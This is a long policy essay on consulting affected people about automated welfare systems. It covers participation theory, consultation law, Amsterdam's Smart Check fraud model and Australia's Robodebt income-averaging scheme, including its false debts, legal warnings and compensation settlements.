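A tenant who will lose her rent money if she refuses consent has little real choice, even though consent looks like the strongest protection. An appeal can restore her payments but leaves the software running for everyone else. Consultation covers the whole system, but the city can still go ahead after hearing every objection.

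Sherry Arnstein, a former US government adviser on citizen participation, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give citizens in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her eight rungs, from lowest to highest, are manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. On the lowest two, officials try to win people over or treat their objections as a problem to cure. Arnstein called the middle three tokenism, because people may speak, or even sit on a committee, but officials remain free to ignore them. People can bargain with officials or overrule them only on the top three.

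The ladder helps identify a committee that looks more powerful than it is, but it is a poorer guide to what people should want. Many tenants would rather have the city fix its software than spend their evenings running it, and a committee with full control could treat other tenants badly.

### Three reasons to consult early

The argument for consulting early has three premises: affected people know of harms that assessors miss, they bear the loss if the system goes wrong, and their influence shrinks once the agency has spent money and settled the design.

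*Democratizing AI*, Gilman's guide for policymakers, supports the first premise with the case of Joe Clark, who lost his food-service job during the pandemic. To claim unemployment insurance, he had to upload identity documents to a website that did not work fully on a smartphone. He relies on a smartphone to get online, as do about a third of low-income people, and any of them could have warned the designers. But the designers could also have found the fault by watching a few claimants use the site, without asking for their opinions. Affected people can also miss harms, especially those visible only in aggregate data.

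Gilman also cites a 2008 review by the US National Academies, which found that public participation in environmental decisions was associated, on average, with better results. Agencies that consult well may do other things well too, so the better results may not be due to consultation alone.

The second premise is plainly true of a tenant whom the software wrongly accuses, but other people also have something at stake. The Arkansas home-care algorithm cut some people's hours and raised those of almost as many others, so a meeting of everyone affected might have been almost evenly divided. Bearing the loss gives people a strong claim to be heard, but it doesn't show that they will agree or that their view should prevail.

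On the third premise, people's influence shrinks after a decision but need not disappear. In 2019 a landlord told tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn that facial recognition would replace their keys. Gilman describes how the tenants protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, after which the landlord dropped the plan. Changing the landlord's mind at that stage took them much more effort than answering a letter would have.

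Consultation can also come too early. David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, and hard to change once they do. A seasonal worker who hears only that the city wants "a data-driven approach to fraud" can't warn it that her income will look suspicious. The city should therefore consult people at least twice, first on whether to build or buy anything and again when there is a draft to criticise. Waiting is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime, and the second round can supply some of that information.

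### What ECHO tested

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, asked people about short invented stories to try to get useful answers before a system exists. The stories covered two uses of AI, diagnosing disease and hiring. For each use, the researchers chose five sources of bias, such as training data that leaves out part of the population, and four parties: an individual patient or applicant, a marginalised group, a developer, and the hospital or company. Each combination had its own story, for a total of 40.

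The respondents were 251 students, most of them in science and technology, at two European universities. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two stories and chose up to two harms from a list for each. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions for every story. The researchers recorded the harms that at least half the respondents chose or, if no harm reached half, the most popular ones.

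The choices varied with the setting. In stories about patients, the most common choice was damage to health and well-being, which 80% picked when the model was too simple for the task. In stories about job applicants, it was usually lost opportunity, which 72% picked when the company had tested its software on unrepresentative data.

The evidence that different biases suggest different harms is weaker. The researchers tested this separately for each of the eight pairings of a party with a use. One result was clear (p = 0.001) and would remain significant after a strict correction for running eight tests (0.05 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.006). Four others had p-values between 0.07 and 0.10, which the researchers call tentative, and three showed no detectable difference. Each story received only about 16 responses.

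ECHO does little to test whether affected people know things that assessors miss. Most respondents did not hold the roles in the stories, there was no expert panel to compare them with, and they could choose harms only from the researchers' list, with nowhere to write in a new one. The list came from Shelby and colleagues' five kinds of harm, leaving out harms to society as a whole. An agency could improve on this cheaply by giving the stories to real claimants and adding a blank line for harms not on the list.

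### How early the law requires consultation

Four legal sources show how much the timing of consultation can vary. The Aarhus Convention is a 1998 UN treaty on public rights in environmental matters. The English rule comes from court decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Recital 96 is part of the introduction to the AI Act.

| Standard | What it covers | When people have their say | Force |
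|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus Convention, Article 6(4) | Permits for projects with significant environmental effects | Early, "when all options are open" | Binds the countries that have joined |
| English common law | Public bodies that have to consult or choose to | While proposals are at a formative stage | Courts can declare the consultation unlawful |
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Assessments of high-risk uses of personal data | No stage given, but the assessment must come before the processing | A duty only "where appropriate" |
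| AI Act, recital 96 | Assessments under Article 27 | During the assessment | None; deployers "could" involve affected groups |

The Aarhus standard is the strictest about timing because it requires consultation while all options are still open, which is no longer the case once an agency has chosen its software. But it covers environmental decisions, so it would apply more readily to a data centre than to the benefit software running inside it.

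The English rule dates from a 1985 case about schools in the London borough of Brent. A public body must consult at a formative stage, explain its reasons well enough for people to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and conscientiously consider their answers. In 2014 the Supreme Court applied these requirements to Haringey, another London borough, which had consulted residents about cutting help with their council tax without properly telling them that there were alternatives. The court declared the consultation unlawful but did not make the borough repeat it. The resulting scheme had by then been in force for 18 months. The rule creates no general duty to consult. Such a duty normally comes from a statute, a promise or an established practice.

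Article 35(9) of the GDPR is wider in one respect, because it applies to companies as well as public bodies. It allows them to protect commercial interests, public interests and security when they seek people's views. EU data-protection regulators have advised organisations to record why they did not consult anyone, or why they departed from what people told them. This advice is useful, but few of the people concerned will see the record.

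Recital 96 helps courts interpret the AI Act but creates no duty, so a deployer could comply with Article 27 by completing its assessment without consulting the people affected.

### Who speaks for people not yet affected

The texts also differ over whom to consult. The GDPR refers to the people whose data an organisation processes, or their representatives. That includes a claimant but probably not the sister who feeds him when his grant stops. The Aarhus Convention is broader, covering anyone who is likely to be affected by the decision or has an interest in it. It treats environmental organisations that meet national requirements as having such an interest.

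A similar rule for welfare software would let a claimants' union speak without first finding a member whom the software had harmed. This matters because nobody can name the people who will need housing benefit in three years. Recent claimants are probably the best guide to what those people will experience. Advice centres see many cases and can describe common problems, while food banks may know people who never managed to apply.

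None of them has a mandate from future claimants. An organisation may mainly reflect its long-standing members, and recent claimants don't include people who never got as far as claiming. A city could ask an organisation how it knows what it reports, and invite some randomly selected claimants as a check.

### Data & Society's toolkit

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (May 2026) gives cities instructions for consulting affected people before a decision. Data & Society produced it with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, after 18 months of trials. It is for organisations without large technical teams.

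The agency first decides when to consult. The toolkit lists six occasions: defining the problem, asking vendors for information, running a pilot, assessing the pilot, deploying the system and responding to a crisis. It advises agencies to start as early as possible, ideally while defining the problem. If the invented city consulted tenants before it contacted any vendor, tenants could question whether fraud was the right problem to work on. If it waited until it was asking vendors for information, tenants could still suggest questions for the vendors, such as how the software treats irregular income.

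The work then has four steps. First, staff plan which community organisations to approach and write to them. Second, they hold two sessions with each group, jointly with the organisation if possible. One is a 90-minute interactive introduction to AI. The other is a short presentation of the proposed system, followed by an hour's discussion of people's hopes, expectations and concerns. The toolkit supplies slides, scripts and consent forms in English and Spanish.

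Third, staff use a template to draw out findings from the discussions. Fourth, they write a report, which Data & Society recommends publishing and sharing with the people who took part.

The list of resources includes interpreters, an accessible room, childcare, snacks, gift cards for participants, a fee for each community organisation and a contact for later questions. A city working with five organisations would need ten sessions, or about 15 hours of meetings, plus preparation.

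Data & Society acknowledges that this process does not quantify a system's effects. A discussion might reveal that seasonal workers are at risk, but the city would still have to count how many the software wrongly flags. The introductory lecture can also shape participants' answers, even unintentionally, because the agency explains AI to them just before asking what they think of its plans. Gilman recommends treating residents as experts on their own lives and giving communities technical advisers, and reports studies in which such advisers improved environmental decisions. Participants could choose an adviser to give the lecture or comment on it. Since the toolkit is voluntary, an agency can follow all of it, publish a report full of objections and still go ahead with its plans.

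### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did something close to this. City officials wanted a fairer way to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and began designing Smart Check in 2019. A few years later, a national scandal over wrongful fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents brought down the Dutch government. The city's investigators could demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review.

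The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, to calculate a risk score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 was flagged. The city left out gender and nationality and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer and personal data commission approved the project.

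Amsterdam officials first presented the plan for Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, in autumn 2021, about two years into the design. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that using an applicant's year of birth was discriminatory, that the data use was out of proportion to the few irregularities it would find, and that the city's use of algorithms lacked transparency and democratic control. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. That figure understates what Smart Check could have found, because the model also looked for serious errors.

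The developers removed age and some other variables, then continued with the project. In Arnstein's terms this was placation, because the council could improve the model but not prevent it. The city's elected councillors had even less influence. They first heard of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

The city's own tests had already found problems with the model. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, shows which groups each version wrongly flagged more often.

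| Stage | Wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the model | Women; Dutch nationals |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%; applicants with a non-Western nationality, almost twice as often as Western ones; men, by 14% |
| After the city reweighted the training data | Men; the gaps between nationalities nearly disappeared |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Women, by 22%; Dutch nationals |

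(The 14% figure for men comes from Pulitzer Center.) These comparisons use the city's definition of fairness, which is based on the share of everyone in a group who was wrongly flagged. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Another definition uses the share of flags that were wrong, and by that measure the same model was worse for Dutch applicants (39.6%, against 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants). When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, narrowing one gap can widen the other. The city chose its definition to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That reason is sensible, but it is a judgement about fairness, and a welfare recipient's opinion on fairness is worth as much as a data scientist's.

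The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one was justified barely changed. A likely reason is that the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants, since over half the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off could have fixed that, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction.

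Chance might explain part of the 22% gap. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about 15% of the time. The true numbers may differ, but this would fit the city's statement that its bias analysis was inconclusive.

The two accounts disagree about the model's performance. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produce fewer false alarms. The newsroom documented its account more fully, publishing its code and the totals it received. However, city staff ran the newsroom's tests for privacy reasons, and they could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. It is also unclear whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, as Pulitzer Center reports,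 or whether the model replaced them, which would mean the pilot had no control group.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the elected council agreed the following April. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the pilot's end to autumn 2024.) The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council had recommended the same thing 20 months earlier, when every official reviewer was in favour. This is good evidence that affected people can see a problem that assessors miss, though Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned against Smart Check before the pilot. The council did not predict which groups the model would treat worst. Lighthouse Reports found that parents were at a disadvantage, which the city had never checked.

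The pilot arguably worked as a pilot should. The city had promised in the Algoritmeregister, the national register of algorithms, to decide afterwards whether the new method was better for Amsterdammers, and it stopped when it could not show that. The project also revealed that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals, and stopping Smart Check left their process in place. Council members had long said the existing system was discriminatory, so the city could have measured its caseworkers' bias without building a model. It has since promised a report on human bias and postponed it several times.

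In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the official notice, says an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, and promises a replacement. In the meantime the city would consult organisations that represent welfare recipients. The notice does not mention Smart Check, so it is not evidence that the city was punishing its critics.

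### What critics say about participation

Mona Sloane and colleagues argued in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that participation is work and that companies often don't pay for it. A claimant who spends an evening explaining her finances is improving somebody else's product. The obvious remedy is to pay her, as the toolkit suggests and as Amsterdam did by giving its council members an allowance. The agency should make sure the payment doesn't count as income, which could reduce her benefit.

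Gilman warns that officials can use participation as "window dressing" for policies they have already chosen. A city can advertise that it consulted welfare recipients and leave out what they said. Amsterdam states on its platform that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in Smart Check's development. That is true of the variables, but it fits poorly with the citizens' request that the city stop, though the platform does report their objections. An agency that has to publish the advice it receives, with its reply to each point, will find it harder to use consultation as window dressing.

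Studies of participatory AI suggest that participants seldom have much power. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects asked people for their views on a system whose purpose others had already settled, and few let them decide whether to build it. Lara Groves and colleagues reported similar findings about commercial AI laboratories in *Going Public* (2023), where practitioners described participation as expensive, scattered across teams and poorly rewarded. Neither study shows that participants' advice was useless. Smart Check's developers dropped age from the model because of the Participation Council, which would benefit anyone the model might have flagged for being young.

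Another complaint is that the people who turn up are unrepresentative, but this matters much less if the agency is looking for harms than if the participants are going to vote. Gilman accepts that traditional hearings attract those with more money and time. Paul de Koning, who managed Smart Check's pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have approved it because there was "too much emotion" about the benefit system. Fifteen people can't show what 35,000 recipients think. But to find a harm, the agency needs only one person to describe it accurately, and can then measure how common it is in a random sample.

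Consultation need not delay a project much. The Participation Council met officials three times over about six months in a project that lasted more than four years, and the city kept working throughout. In an emergency, such as when South Africa launched its grant in 2020, officials may have to pay first and consult within weeks. This urgency is a reason to postpone consultation about payments, but not about an automated check that could cut people off.

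### When consultation should carry a veto

Supporters of a veto can point out that advice is easy to ignore. *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study of the ten largest Dutch cities for the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, describes how Breda used dragnet methods to look for fraud in poor neighbourhoods, against the advice of its own data protection officer. The city admitted knowing that it had no legal basis. A city that overrules its own data protection officer is unlikely to defer to a committee of claimants. A veto would also make officials negotiate early, because they could no longer wait out objections.

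Part of the case against a veto is that elected councillors answer to every resident, including taxpayers and people who would benefit from a new system, while a committee of claimants answers at most to claimants. A veto also protects the existing process, which in Amsterdam was biased against women.

The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples provides a precedent for a veto in narrow circumstances. It isn't a binding treaty, but it states that nobody may relocate an indigenous people without its free, prior and informed consent. A veto is reasonable in this case because the harm is irreversible, it falls on an identifiable group, and the group has its own institutions to decide for it. For automated systems, it also seems necessary that refusing doesn't leave other people in serious danger. A residents' association that could refuse face recognition at the doors of its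 own building would meet all four conditions fairly well, since tenants can't replace their faces if the data leaks, and they could keep using keys if the association refused.

Advice from affected people is enough when the agency can quickly undo the effects, or when those people have conflicting interests that an elected body is better placed to settle. The agency should reply in writing and let people raise the matter again if the system changes. This would be enough, for example, for a city choosing the layout of an online form.

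Welfare screening falls between the two. A wrongful investigation can delay money that someone needs for rent, but claimants are a large, changing and divided group. Here an objection could suspend the project until elected councillors have voted on it in public, which would stop officials from proceeding on their own without giving claimants the final decision. Bagchi reports that when Amsterdam's audit office examined Smart Check, it found that the city's leadership was not making the hard political decisions about whether to use certain algorithms.

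Under such a rule, the Participation Council's letter of March 2022 would have brought Smart Check before the elected council a year before councillors first heard of it. They might still have approved the pilot, but they would have had to explain why to the people it would score.

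## Robodebt: the four questions applied to one system

Robodebt is the popular name for the scheme that Australia ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A computer compared tax records with the earnings people had declared, and the government treated unexplained differences as debts. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment on compensation, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

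The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how this happened and made recommendations. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

### How averaging created false debts

The Department of Human Services paid benefits, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. Under that law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depends on their earnings in that fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office as a total for a longer period, up to a whole financial year. Robodebt divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period.

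Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100 in that fortnight (the figures are invented). A woman works for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no earnings and receives the full benefit for 13 fortnights. Her employer reports paying her A$26,000 for the year.

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
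|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Her earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | She made no claim | A$50 |
| False debt | None | A$450 |

She owes nothing, but averaging gives her a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. The department often added a 10% penalty, which would bring it to A$6,435. Averaging also halves her apparent earnings in the months she worked, but she claimed no benefit then, so nothing offsets the debt. If her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the method would have given the right answer for her, though not for a casual worker whose hours changed every week. Peter Whiteford, the inquiry's expert on welfare policy, explained on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

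Before Robodebt, Human Services had compared tax records with declared earnings for years. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches, and asked employers for details if necessary. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement.

Under Robodebt, people had to explain the mismatch themselves, usually online and sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If the woman in the example didn't respond, the department would average her earnings, and it could do so even if she logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year.

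### The promised saving

Robodebt followed fixed rules, so it had no reward signal for engineers to correct. Its operator, the government, had an incentive to save money. In 2015 the government adopted welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", although the Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule.

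The forecast relied on 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, about 14 times as many per year as officers had been doing. The department could afford this only if its staff did little work on each review. The system's designers left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to force people online. The forecast also treated mismatches as likely debts and ignored that officers had probably already recovered most of the money from those years.

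The Department of Human Services spent almost nothing on people who never replied to its letters, and they usually ended up with a debt. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. An agency trying to pay people correctly would have seen the low response rate as a reason to fix its letters, but the department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots.

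### What the department counted

Human Services knew how many debts it had raised using averaged income, but not how many of them were wrong. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had such a debt, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

It is still uncertain how many of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts had really been overpaid. The court settlement has a category for those who turned out, after a proper calculation, to owe at least as much as the government had taken from them. Averaging couldn't prove the debts, so they were unlawful even when the person did owe money.

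A count of debts also missed the distress the letters caused. Someone who paid a false debt because she couldn't find her old payslips would have counted as a successful recovery. By January 2017 the media had reported a young man's suicide and families receiving demands at Christmas. Beach refers to "many documented cases" of deaths connected to the debts.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped it

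Ministers and the heads of the two departments could have stopped the scheme at any time. Warnings about its legality began before Cabinet approved it.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubt that averaging fits the law | Human Services keeps averaging in the plan |
| February 2015 | A briefing tells ministers that the law would have to change | Morrison approves further work, but the proposal that reaches Cabinet in March omits averaging and claims that no new law is needed |
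| From 2016 | Tribunal members reject averaged debts | Human Services corrects those cases and carries on |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice finds averaging impermissible | Social Services neither has the advice finalised nor acts on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advise that averaging cannot prove the debt in a court case, *Masterton* | Human Services recalculates the debt as nil, hoping to end the case, and seeks further advice |
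| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches a similar conclusion | The government abandons debts based only on averaging in November |

The Royal Commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal problem had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Morrison had not acted corruptly, but that a Human Services manager, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal.

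The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could cancel a person's debt but could not suspend the scheme. In 431 cases its members were not satisfied that debts calculated by averaging were accurate, while 114 decisions accepted averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The Royal Commission found that those 114 decisions had not considered the relevant law. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that the tribunal heard first-level cases in private and did not publish its decisions in them, so someone who won could not easily warn others.

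Human Services could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level to settle the question. Instead, it complied with each ruling for that one person and otherwise ignored it. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the debts (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who had no power to order a halt, began examining the scheme in early 2017. Social Services gave him new in-house advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials sent him the 2014 document and falsely said the plan had since changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

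Human Services paused the online system in January to fix problems with it, and resumed it after the Ombudsman reported in April that it complied with the law. This outside review was based on false information, but ministers used it to answer critics, which made the scheme harder to stop.

Staff warnings had little effect either. In a statement titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Prime Minister of Australia, a political opponent of the previous government, accused it of ignoring concerns from public servants, victims and lawyers. The Royal Commission itself also described pressure for savings spreading down through management, and recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff".

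### Consultation

The departments consulted no outside welfare groups about how the scheme would affect people. In December 2016, about three months after the full launch, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister for human services. It objected to averaging, to penalties for people the department might never have reached, and to the difficulty of finding old pay records.

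ACOSS's *Submission to the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) argues that designing automated systems with their users is the best way to find problems before they do harm. ACOSS's 2016 letter supports this claim, because in it ACOSS identified the main fault without access to the departments' legal advice. But ACOSS had already seen the debts by then, and it might not have found the fault from a plan alone.

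### The end of the scheme and the compensation

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and a class action began the same day. Shortly afterwards, the government finalised its settlement of a second court case, *Amato*, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government would certainly lose part of the class action. The government then agreed to cancel debts based wholly or partly on averaging and refund what people had paid.

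The class action settled for A$112 million on top of the refunds. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021. He was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy (The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021)). About 45% of recipients got less than A$100, according to SBS News.

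The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, and two class members used them to challenge the settlement. They alleged that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Many people can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, while those with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. Relatives who suffered psychiatric illness after a death linked to a debt can also claim. The last payments may not arrive until July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

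Officials have faced few penalties. ACOSS reported that the public service commissioner found 97 breaches of the code of conduct by 12 people, but could not sanction two former department heads because they had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had acted corruptly, but did not recommend prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

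The scheme also failed to save money. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies at A$971 million, not counting the first settlement and the inquiry. Nobody knows whether the scheme recovered enough in genuine overpayments to cover the cost of collecting them.

### Would one better answer have been enough?

The four failures reinforced one another. The promised saving gave officials a reason not to look for false debts, and without a count of false debts they could keep reporting progress. The people with the power to stop the scheme were also responsible for delivering the saving. Claimants could have told them what was wrong, but had no say until the demands arrived.

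A better objective would probably have prevented most of the harm. The government could have asked Human Services to correct underpayments as well as overpayments, and credited it only with debts confirmed by payslips or employers. An averaged debt would then have earned the department no credit until somebody confirmed it. Some false debts would have remained, since officers already used averaging occasionally. But the scheme would have been very different, and Cabinet might not have wanted it without the large saving.

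Better measurement could have prevented the harm if it had come early enough. Officers could have checked a random sample of averaged debts from the 2015 pilot against payslips. If many had proved false, the government would have lost much of the forecast saving and the main reason to launch. The same evidence would probably have had less effect after the launch. By January 2017 ministers had heard about many wrong debts, and they responded by attacking the people who complained.

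An independent body with the power to suspend the scheme might have spared people almost three more years of it. Suspension would still have come too late for many of the 99,404 people who already had debts based on averaged income by the end of that January, and officials might have misled the body as they misled the Ombudsman. A trigger for suspension that did not depend on officials' honesty would have been safer. For instance, a rule could have required the department either to appeal or to stop averaging after ten tribunal rulings against the practice.

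Consultation alone is the least likely to have worked. The proposal to Cabinet claimed that the scheme would not change how officials assessed income. If ACOSS had received the same description, it would have had little reason to object. An honest description would have given ACOSS time to alert Parliament or find a lawyer before anyone received a demand, but the departments could still have gone ahead, as they did after its letter in 2016.

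### Was the real fault that it was unlawful?

The four questions do not cover whether a system is legal. Someone could reasonably object that illegality was Robodebt's real fault, and that a firm legal answer in 2015 would have prevented the scheme in the form it took. Years of complaints and tribunal rulings had failed to end the scheme, but the Solicitor-General's advice helped end it within about two months.

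The objection is right that assessors should ask about legality, and they should ask about it first. But officials were warned about the law in 2014 and carried on for five years. The promised saving helps explain why, as does the lack of anyone outside the departments who could make them stop.

Robodebt could have done much of the same harm even if it had been legal. Parliament could have passed a law allowing averaging, though the Royal Commission thought a retrospective change would have met strong opposition. The woman in the example would then have faced the same demand for A$5,850, with much less chance of getting a court to cancel it. The Commission asked Whiteford to consider whether such a law would fit long-standing policy, according to the summary of his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). He found averaging completely inconsistent with the welfare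 policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

In this case a legal check would also have exposed the bad proxy. Australian law bases payments on each fortnight's earnings so that people get support when they have little money, and a yearly average doesn't show when that was. In a country where the law let officials choose how to assess income, a legal check would not reliably find the same mistake.

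### Reforms since the inquiry

The Australian Government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations outright or in principle. The Commission recommended that every budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on this point, and that department heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. These changes directly address the concealment of 2015 and 2017, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that they are now in place.

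Reform of automated decisions has been slower. The Royal Commission wanted a common legal framework, published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit automated systems. iTnews reported in July 2026 that the attorney-general was still developing the framework, and that the information commissioner had found that only four of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so. A government bill on disability support would let computers make decisions that call for judgement, and Australia's aged-care tool already sets funding levels that assessors can't override.

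The government finished consulting the public on the framework in January 2025 but, as of November 2026, had given no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September. It would require agencies to tell people when a decision is automated, explain the basis for it and let them ask for a review. The lower house was still considering it in November.
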